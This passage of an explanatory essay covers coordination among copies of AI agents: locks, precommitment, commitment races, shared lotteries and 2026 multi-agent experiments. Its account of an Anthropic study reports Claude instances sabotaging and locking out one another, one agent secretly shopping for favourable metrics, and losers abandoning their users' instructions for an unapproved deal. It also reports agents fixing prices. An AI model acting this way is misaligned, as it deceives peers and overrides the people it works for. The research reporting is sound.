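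Assigning areas in advance can also limit what agents find. In another experiment, Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws in two ways. Independent agents running Mythos Preview each searched an assigned area, and together they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A swarm of 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum found 266 using 27 million tokens. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents. Within the core code, the two groups found a similar number of flaws per token, but only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

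### Stale locks and failed leaders

A stale lock is one whose holder has crashed or forgotten it. The usual remedy is a lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Language models are poorly suited to managing leases. Carlini notes that Claude can't tell the time and will spend hours running tests if left alone. The software around the agent should therefore renew the lease while the agent is working and release it when the agent stops.

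Leases create a new risk, because an agent may keep working after its lease expires. Suppose agent A locks a file, stalls, and loses its lease. Agent B then locks the file and changes it. When A resumes, it may overwrite B's work. To prevent this, the system can number the leases in order. If A's lease is number 7 and B's is number 8, the storage system rejects any change from A once it has received a change made under lease 8.

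Leaders can fail too. If a leader crashes, other agents can detect that its regular signals have stopped and elect a new one using random timers, as in Raft. But Cursor's lone executor failed while still running, by refusing to create enough tasks or announcing that the project was complete, and regular signals would not have revealed this. Cursor's earlier design had a separate judge to check whether the work was finished, and its final design divided the planning to reduce the load on any one leader.

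### Who hands out the labels

Labels are only as reliable as the process that assigns them. The International Civil Aviation Organization allocates aircraft addresses in blocks by region. There are about 16.8 million possible addresses, so duplicates result from mistakes rather than a shortage. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2011), found aircraft flying in Europe with incorrect addresses and warned that duplicates could be hazardous. TCAS also uses the address to identify the other aircraft, so a duplicate can prevent an alert as well as leave a tie unbroken.

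A dishonest agent can also forge its label. An ICE device could always send the largest possible number to take control of every disputed call. This hardly matters when both sides want the call to work, but a forged label in TCAS could be dangerous, because a false transmission with a very low address could, in principle, make a real aircraft reverse direction. Security researchers have used a testbed to study radio attacks on TCAS.

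The robots in one warehouse have no reason to cheat, and their owner can number them. Likewise, a company that launches a team of coding agents can give each one a different number or task. But the hundred restaurant assistants work for different people, who would all like the highest rank and have no reason to trust a number that another assistant gives itself. The restaurant's booking system could rank requests by arrival time, though this would favour the assistants with the fastest connections.

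## Precommitment and shared lotteries

Agents that work for different owners may reject any ranking that puts them last. One of them can still decide the order by precommitting, which means making itself unable to give way. This works well if only one agent does it, but badly if two copies both do, because then neither can give way.

### Winning by giving up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked who backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather back up than stay there forever, and each knows this about the other, so logic alone doesn't determine who gives way. Schelling argued that in such situations a party can win by visibly and irreversibly giving up its freedom to concede.

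His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The usual illustration of precommitment is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. Precommitment works similarly in the doorway game with unequal shares. If robot A locks its controller into Go and proves this to robot B before B chooses, B gets 1 for waiting and −4 for going. B therefore waits, and A gets 2.

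### Why two copies both commit

If committing first is wise for A, it is also wise for B, which runs the same policy in a matching situation. Both robots then commit to Go and crash.

Schelling described the same danger for people who bargain by letter. A commitment binds its author on signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross in the post, both parties can end up bound to incompatible positions. Radio messages are faster, but if one takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, any two robots that commit within 50 milliseconds of each other have the same problem, and copies that react to the same event may well commit that close together.

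A party can also gain from being unreachable, because news of the other party's commitment can't deter it. If one robot switched off its receiver for this reason, its copy would do the same, and neither would learn that the other had committed.

The table shows what the robots get in the unequal-shares game under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A commits to Go | 2 | 1 |
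| Both commit to Go | −4 | −4 |
| Mixed equilibrium: each goes with probability 2/7 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Best rule both must share: each goes with probability 3/14 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fair shared lottery decides who goes (average) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A chance to commit creates a second doorway problem before the first, since the robots now do well only if exactly one commits. Suppose each robot privately randomizes whether to commit, both then see the result, and they play the mixed equilibrium if neither has committed. In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, each commits with probability 12/47, or about 26%, and gets about 0.47 on average. This is better than 0.29, but mainly because the robots have two chances to differ instead of one.

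### Should a copy stick to the shared rule?

With unequal shares, the rule worth 0.32 is not an equilibrium, because a robot whose copy follows the rule does better by going. But A and B reason identically, so if A decides to break the rule, B will too.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a definition of equilibrium for similar agents. Each agent assumes that if it switches strategies, the other will make the same switch with probability b. The agents are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain from any switch. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, while exact copies, for which b = 1, must play the best strategy they can both share.

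In the doorway game, each robot's equilibrium probability of going is:

(2 + b) / [7(1 + b)]

This falls from 2/7 (about 29%) at b = 0 to about 24% at b = 1/2 and 3/14 (about 21%) at b = 1. Robots that think they are more alike should therefore be more reluctant to go.

The reasoning for sticking to the rule is controversial. Evidential decision theory supports it because it treats an agent's choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, and one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's, so two robots that follow this theory end up back at 2/7.

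Kundu and colleagues also gave nine language models a score for how similar they were to the other player. They mainly used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. In Chicken, the score affected the models' choices mostly when it was low. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, so a model may treat another agent as its copy based on irrelevant evidence.

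### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalized the danger of early commitment. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore the past, including any bad behaviour that led to the present choice. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. It therefore wants to commit before the other agent does, even if it hasn't thought carefully about what to commit to.

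An agent that learns or works out another's commitment while still free to choose is in the weaker position, even if the other agent didn't commit earlier in time. Agents therefore have a reason to avoid learning about each other until they have committed, although learning more would help them all avoid a disaster.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of a fair deal, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Exact copies would share a definition of fairness, but they could still both commit to going first through a door if their policy had no rule for taking turns.

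One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. *The Commitment Races problem* replies that agents face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose better commitments. Another objection is that people rarely carry out such destructive threats. Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself more easily than people can, by changing its own code, and that concern for reputation might restrain it less. He presented the argument tentatively and wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

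A possible defence is to make aggressive commitments unprofitable. Suppose the robots could use a fair lottery worth 1.5 each, but A commits to Go. If B yields with probability 11/12 and otherwise goes too, A gets on average:

2 × 11/12 − 4 × 1/12 = 1.5

A therefore gains nothing over the lottery, and would do worse if B yielded slightly less often. With this defence, B gets an average of 0.58 instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding. The defence also deters A only if A knows about it before committing and cares about the result. If A has already committed, the robots crash in one encounter out of twelve. If both have committed, neither can use the defence.

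*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still made the much weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

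### Programs that read each other's code

A conditional commitment such as "I will go unless you have committed to going" is safer than "I will go" because it takes the other agent's commitment into account. But two copies that both adopt it still need to know what to do when each finds the same condition in the other.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives such commitments a precise form. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit it, they cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who changed does worse, so neither has a reason to change.

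A program that cooperates if the other program's code equals its own solves the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating is the same action for both players. If two robots at a door both ran "if your code equals mine, go", they would crash, and if the rule ended in "wait", neither would move. Checking that the codes match confirms that the robots are copies, but it doesn't determine which one goes first.

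Tennenholtz's general solution adds a tie-breaker. All players submit the same text, but each program can also read its player's number. For the doorway game, the program could be:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, go if you are player 1 and wait if you are player 2.
2. If it is different, go with probability 2/7.

When both robots use the program, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If player 2 instead submits a program that always goes, player 1's program detects the difference and goes with probability 2/7. Player 2 then gets 2 × 5/7 − 4 × 2/7, or about 0.29. Waiting would also earn it about 0.29, so any other program earns player 2 less than the 1 it gets by using the same program as player 1.

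Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any combination of independent strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. In the doorway game, that minimum is 0.29. The robots still can't each get a fair 1.5, because independent choices produce the full total of 3 only if one robot always goes and the other always waits. The computer that runs the programs also has to supply the player numbers, so this is a form of role assignment.

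Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs count as different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate their opponents instead. These programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same way, however the opponents' code is written. But a robot that simulates its copy at the door still can't tell from the result which of them should go.

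Language models can already play games of this kind. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that could read each other's code. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, so being able to read an opponent's code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### A lottery that both robots obey

The robots can each get 1.5 on average if both follow a coin flip to decide who goes. The economist Robert Aumann developed the theory of such arrangements in 1974. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes a mediator who randomly draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player only its own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

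At the door, the mediator chooses "A goes, B waits" or "B goes, A waits" with equal probability. Each robot can tell from its own instruction what the other will do, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither robot gains by disobeying. Unlike the rule worth 0.32, the lottery therefore needs no promise or punishment to make the robots obey. It also reaches the highest possible total, because exactly one robot goes every time.

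In some games, it matters that the instructions are private. UPC's lecture slides *Solution concepts* (2026) use a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 4 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A fair traffic light, which lets exactly one driver go, gives each an average of 3.

A mediator can raise this to 3.33 by choosing with equal probability among "both stop", "only the first goes" and "only the second goes". A driver told to stop can't tell whether the other has the same instruction. For that driver, stopping and going are each worth 2.5 on average, so there is no reason to disobey. If the instructions were public, either driver would go after hearing that the other had been told to stop.

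A designer can compute the best arrangement of this kind with standard software. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) formulates the task as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of human participants in recent laboratory experiments followed the mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why.

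*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains how software agents can use a shared random number instead of a live mediator. Every policy reads the same number and looks it up in the same table, which lists an action for each agent. Each agent then takes the action listed for it.

Shared randomness can't break the symmetry between copies by itself. If both robots read the same number and look in the same column, they do the same thing, so each needs to know which column is its own. A traffic light works because each driver can see which road the green light faces. The robots could use their serial numbers, with the lower-numbered robot going first on heads and the higher-numbered one on tails. The serial numbers break the symmetry, and the coin keeps the same robot from going first every time.

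### A coin that neither side controls

Robots with different owners may not trust each other to toss the coin. They can toss a fair one together using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender can't change the contents, and the receiver can't read them until the sender opens it.

In practice, a robot can combine its secret number with a long random string and put both through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short code, called a digest, that doesn't reveal the number. It is also practically impossible to find a different number and string that give the same digest. The robots can then settle the order as follows:

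1. Each robot draws a secret random number and sends the other its digest.
2. Once both digests have arrived, the robots reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the digest.
3. They add the two numbers. If the sum is even, the robot with the smaller digest goes first, and if it is odd, the other robot does.

Each robot has to choose its number before it knows anything about the other's. If either number is truly random, the sum is even half the time, so one honest robot is enough to make the coin fair. A dishonest robot could try many strings until it found a small digest, but this wouldn't help, because the larger digest is equally likely to win.

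The robots must reject matching digests. Otherwise a cheating robot could copy the other's digest, wait for the other to reveal its number, and then send the same number. The sum of two equal numbers is always even, so the result would no longer be random. Two honest robots that share a random seed would also send matching digests, and would need a new source of randomness before trying again.

Only one party needs to commit if the two take turns. *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) describes a protocol in which Alice commits to a random bit, Bob openly sends a random bit, and Alice then reveals hers. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If Alice's commitment leaked a little information about her bit, Bob could bias the result, but only by a correspondingly small amount.

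Alice learns the result before Bob does, so she could refuse to reveal her bit when she has lost. They can agree that whoever fails to reveal loses, but a broken radio would then look like cheating. At a door, the safest response to a missing message is for both robots to wait and start again. A robot that withholds its bit after losing can then cause delays but not crashes.

Language models should get their secret numbers from a real random source. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents decided, without communicating, whether to participate in an activity. Each group did best if about a third of its agents participated. When all four agents saw the same random identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those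 running Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently, about 20% of groups would have been unanimous.

The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Even when they were told to choose randomly and independently, 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous. But when each agent received its own random number, all three models in that test followed it in all 768 answers. If a model in a commit-and-reveal protocol derived its "secret" number from a visible identifier, an opponent could predict the number and control the result of the coin flip.

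### When agents honour the result

A fair coin doesn't help if the loser ignores the result. In the doorway game, the loser has a reason to accept it, because a payoff of 1 is still better than a deadlock or a crash. In some other disputes, the loser has much less reason to cooperate.

In *Trilemma* (2026), language models negotiated on behalf of colleagues with conflicting needs. A message mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents flipped a coin in only two. In one of those, an agent had promised to abide by the result, lost, and kept its promise. Agents more often refused to flip, since for some of them the coin meant a 50% chance of the outcome they were trying to avoid. In another run, an agent reinterpreted the rule for the draw, and two others checked message timestamps to see whether it was right.

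Anthropic studied a sharper conflict in August 2026. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to translate the same server software from Python into another programming language. Each instance had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The instances were nearly copies, but their instructions conflicted, so they could not all succeed.

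Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The company ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent stopped taking part.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict.
- Unsettled: the conflict continued until time ran out.

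With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic concluded that greater capability doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative, since its most capable models were also quick to lock others out.

In many of the successful truces, the agents explained their conflicting instructions to one another and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to a contest over which language made the software run best. In one, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed it the project, as they had agreed.

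As in the lottery at the door, the agents in the contest accepted a procedure before they knew the result. But the contest was easier to manipulate than a coin toss. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents also abandoned their own users' instructions in order to honour a deal that those users had never approved.

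## Experiments with several copies of one language model

The Claude agents that ended their dispute with a truce could leave each other messages. Several experiments from 2026 limited or prevented communication between copies of one model, or between very similar agents, and measured how often they got in each other's way.

### Thirteen models against their own copies

The single-round games of Sinishaw and colleagues are the extreme case, because the players knew they were copies but had no messages or history to go on. Each copy saw a table of payoffs, tried to maximize its own reward and stated a probability for every action. The researchers then calculated the pair's average joint payoff from the two sets of probabilities. They ran about 53,000 games in total, covering seven kinds of two-player game, with two to ten actions, and several kinds of team game.

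The score compares the pair's joint payoff (a) with the best possible joint payoff (O), the worst possible (W) and a Nash benchmark (N). N is the joint payoff in the least rewarding equilibrium where both players follow the same strategy.

- If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N).
- If a is less than N, the score is (a − N)/(N − W).

In one of the games, battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. When two copies chose option A, they got 3 and 2, for a total of 5. In the mixed equilibrium, they would have averaged 1.2 each, or 2.4 in total. If 5 is the best total and 0 the worst, matching scores 1 and failing to match scores −1.

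Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games that reward both players for cooperating. In the anti-coordination game, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5. Larger open-weight models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

The two frontier models ran on their developers' servers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four kinds, including anti-coordination, and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three.

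*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one instance of a model could write a message that helped another instance pick the right word from a pair. The seven models tested mostly succeeded when they could write freely, and instances of the same model did better together than instances of different models.

### How identical players managed to differ

The randomness in how a model picks each word can't alone explain the high anti-coordination scores.

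In a plain version of the game with k actions, any two different choices earn the full payoff and two equal choices earn nothing. If both copies state the same probabilities, they do best by giving each action a probability of 1/k. They then choose different actions with probability 1 − 1/k, which equals the benchmark, so they score 0.

If each copy picks one of k actions at random and states it with certainty, the pair scores 1 when the actions differ and −1 when they match, so its average score is 1 − 2/k. This is 0 with two actions and 0.8 with ten, and it averages 0.57 over the nine game sizes. A positive score can therefore come from luck. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and real models would score below 0.57 by luck because they favour some options over others.

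The copies probably knew which player they were, since Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two instances "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, a model could reason that player 1 should take the first action and player 2 the second. The payoffs may also have helped, because the researchers avoided round numbers to prevent ties. If "A, B" had a slightly higher total payoff than "B, A", both copies could aim for it, but each would still need to know which player it was.

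However, the paper's discussion attributes the failures to the absence of any "player index to break the tie". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the prompts would show which is correct. If the prompts included the numbers, the Gemma models had them too and still collided.

Other experiments suggest that a label helps only if the model associates it with a particular action. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies had to divide up coloured balls without communicating. Calling one copy the leader and the other the follower did not help, and the pair never finished the task with the randomness turned off. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings of different models mostly chose player A's preferred option in battle of the sexes, whichever model was player A. They may have been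 deferring to the first player, but that option was also listed first.

Sinishaw and colleagues report no games in which the players didn't know they were copies, so the study can't show whether this knowledge helped. Knowing made things worse in the Cat and Dog game that Hayler and colleagues used. Before they were told that their partner was an identical instance, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall more than 95% of the time, which is the right choice for players without a shared code. When told, they removed it only about half the time when they saw a dog.

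The researchers also can't tell how much of the gap between the hosted and open-weight models comes from ability, because the two groups ran on different systems and played different numbers of games. The hosted models didn't play the team games, in which four to six copies formed two teams, because those cost too much to run. In team games with two actions, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below the benchmark in a congestion game, where everybody loses when too many choose the same resource. With three actions, nearly every score in every kind of game was close to zero or negative.

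### Five copies at a table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for language models. Five copies of one model play the philosophers for up to 30 time steps. At each step, every copy sees whether its two forks are free and can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A copy with both forks eats and then releases them automatically. If two copies reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it.

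The standard prompt includes the name of the problem, an explanation of deadlock and a request to avoid it. In the main test, all five copies act at once and can't communicate. In another version, they act in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones did. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Player | Deadlock, acting at once | Range | Meals per step, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
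|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 59–88% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 5–30% | 0.30 | 0% |

The ranges are wide because each figure comes from only 20 or 30 episodes. GPT-5.2 may be no better or worse than random choice at avoiding deadlock, and the order of the models in the middle could easily change with more data.

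GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each ate about 50% more meals than the random players, although the random players deadlocked least often. Random players avoid deadlock partly by putting forks down for no reason, which also stops them from eating.

The test for deadlock is also strict. It records a deadlock at any step when all five forks are in use and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still end the deadlock by putting a fork down.

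### Why Claude got stuck when taking turns

Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 12 of 20 episodes when they acted in turn, even though this should make the problem easy because the schedule breaks the symmetry.

The action records show that these failures differed from the classic one, in which each philosopher in the circle holds one fork. In its failed episodes, Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with about 11% for Gemini in its successful ones. Most of Claude's other actions were attempts to take forks that weren't available. No philosopher ever held two forks or put one down, so time ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a higher temperature or a prompt that discourages waiting would probably help, but they didn't test either.

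The figures for acting in turn should be read with some caution because the paper gives two rules for when an episode that runs out of time counts as a deadlock. In the main text, it counts if any philosopher has not eaten a target number of meals, while in the appendix it counts if there has been no progress. The researchers can't have applied the first rule as written, because GPT-5.2 has a deadlock rate of 0% when acting in turn but averaged about 3.5 meals per episode, too few for five philosophers to eat once each.

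The copies of Claude failed even though they had what they needed to act differently. They shared a habit of waiting for someone else to move, like two robots that both keep yielding at a door long after one could have gone through.

### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often. In these tests, all the philosophers acted simultaneously.

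| Change | Deadlock | Range | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% | 84–100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 64–95% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 70–95% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0–16% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 1–24% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to think about the neighbours | 5% | 1–24% | 0.59 |
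| Prompt to vary the timing | 0% | 0–16% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an order for taking forks | 0% | 0–16% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 4–26% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. All five copies announce their plans at the same moment, so they can all announce the same plan before seeing each other's messages. With more rounds, the copies can notice the clash and revise their plans before acting. Small chance differences between their messages then probably lead to an arrangement they all accept. Gemini's copies did what they had announced 76% of the time. Three rounds of discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model.

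The order for taking forks is a form of role assignment in which even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. They therefore can't all end up holding the fork on the same side, which would be a deadlock. Gemini followed this rule so exactly that the number of meals was the same in all 20 episodes. These were in effect one episode repeated 20 times, so the absence of deadlocks is weaker evidence than it would be from 20 varied episodes. The identical results do show, however, that Gemini could follow a rule reliably once it had one.

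However, the philosophers shared the food unevenly, and the fairness score was the lowest of any condition in the study. Under this rule, some neighbours reach for the same fork first and the lower-numbered one always gets it, so the same philosophers can keep losing.

The paper contradicts itself about its "symmetry-breaking" timing prompt. The description of the method says the prompt instructs every philosopher to sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork. The results attribute the low number of meals to an "asymmetric rule" that leaves philosopher 0 with less food, as if the prompt had singled out one philosopher. The introduction also uses "symmetry-breaking" for a rule under which one philosopher takes the forks in reverse order.

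The prompt printed in the appendix matches the first description: it gives all five copies the same advice and mentions no philosopher by number. The absence of deadlocks therefore shows that copies can avoid deadlock by varying their own timing, at least in 20 episodes. They did better than their bias in coin flips would suggest, although a philosopher only has to act at a different time from some of the others, and they get many chances to do so. However, they ate fewer than half as many meals as they did with the fixed order.

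The prompt to think about the neighbours also advises the philosophers to consider waiting if everybody is likely to reach for a fork. This is close to the advice in the timing prompt, so the neighbours prompt tests more than reasoning about other minds.

Deadlock was less likely at a larger table because more philosophers had to reach the same way at once. Suppose that at each of 30 steps every philosopher independently reaches left 58% of the time and right otherwise, and that a deadlock occurs if they all reach the same way. The chance of a deadlock at some point is then 91% with five philosophers and 13% with ten. These figures are close to Gemini's 90% and 10%, but the match is partly luck because the philosophers in the experiment did not reach for a fork at every step. Llama's deadlock rate also fell at the larger table, from 77% to 17%.

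Nearly all the evidence for the remedies comes from this one model, which is now old. Llama is the only other model that was tried with a larger table. One round of messages raised its deadlock rate from 77% to 93%, which is a reason to be careful about the other results, although a difference of that size could be chance.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, agents had far more freedom than a choice between two forks. In an early version of the fantasy game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would both have chosen that name at least 35% of the time, even though the number of possible names was practically unlimited.

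The same thing happened with larger choices. When agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build an impressive project of its own, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate and could easily have divided up the ideas, but they didn't. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

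The most damaging case involved a queue for computing jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about one job per 20,000 requests. Thirty such programs would send that many requests in about 45 minutes.

Each of these agents came up with the same bad solution on its own, whereas ordinary clients retry together because someone programmed them to. But the queue result is weaker evidence about copies than it seems, because any agent that cares only about its own jobs gains by asking more often than the others. A group of quite different agents might have flooded the system too.

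Acting alike didn't always help the agents, even where it should have. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that all do the same thing earn the most by cooperating. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other and settled on the same strategy, but it led them all to defect at the same time. In a pricing game, by contrast, acting alike helped the agents, though it would have hurt their customers. Three to eight agents who sold the same product quickly fixed their prices. Even without a private channel, they matched one another to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

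Anthropic presents most of these cases as examples rather than measurements. It does not report how often each one happened, or how a group of people or a mixture of models would have done. The branch name is the most convincing example, because choosing it earned no reward and the task gave no reason to prefer it. The company suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

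### Three agents at a bar

In the job queue, many agents competed for one limited resource. The economist W. Brian Arthur described a simple version of this problem in 1994, using a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Mori and Johnson (2026) gave Arthur's problem to language models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

In each round, three or four agents each decide whether to go to a bar with room for one or two of them. Those who go win a point if the bar is not over capacity and lose one if it is. Those who stay home win a point only if the bar is over capacity. The agents can't communicate, but they see how many went in the last five to ten rounds. The study covered 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

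The natural comparison is an agent that goes with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. On average, exactly C of them then go. With four agents and two places, each flips a fair coin, and the bar is overcrowded when three or four go:

4/16 + 1/16 = 31.25%

With language models, the bar was overcrowded in 53.8% of rounds for a group of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% for a group of larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning. If each pair of agents has correlation ρ and each agent goes with probability p, the variance in the number who go is:

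Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With four agents, even a correlation of 0.2 raises the variance by 60%, so large crowds become more common.

Correlation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the larger models also went too often. An overcrowded bar has at least three visitors, so if the bar is overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds, the average attendance must be at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, which is above capacity. If the agents had gone half the time on average, the bar could have been overcrowded in at most 67% of rounds, however correlated their choices were.

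The runs with three agents and one place support the same conclusion. In each run, all three agents had the same personality prompt.

| Personality | Bar overcrowded |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Likes to do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |
| Random, going one time in three | 26% |

The three optimists expected an empty bar, so they usually all went. Their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round because the few times they stayed home were on different nights. Testing only for correlation would have missed their shared tendency to go. The contrarians are the clearest example of the problem, because three agents who all try to do the opposite of the others end up doing the same thing.

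The paper's main claim, that more capable models do worse, rests on weak evidence. The runs differed in several ways at once, including the personalities and the method of adding randomness, and the two headline rates have no margins of error. Many of the agents had different personalities, so they were similar agents rather than exact copies, and they didn't know that the others were language models. All the models are now old. The "tribes" in the paper are three types of behaviour that the researchers found by sorting the agents afterwards, not groups that the agents formed.

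*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) followed this up with seven agents running very small models. Diverse models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it had room for more. Johnson therefore advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars identical cheap software.

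That advice doesn't follow from the experiment. The "identical" agents that did best under scarcity each chose at random, going with probability C/N, and did not run a language model. With seven cars and two stations, this rule would still overload the chargers about 32% of the time. It works because the draws are private and somebody has set the probability correctly. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all.

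### Results on newer models

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from tests of programs that the models write. In the earlier tests by Hayler and colleagues, models wrote a control program in one attempt, and these programs often clashed with others by the same model. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write, test and revise a program. Each model could test its program only with copies of itself, but was told to write one that would work with strangers.

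The experiments used games including Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks have to work together. The table shows scores for a kitchen in which the cooks must settle on a convention while they play. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions from differently worded prompts.

| Method | Paired with its own copy | Paired with a program from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by self-play | 194 | −30 |
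| Other-play | 175 | −11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

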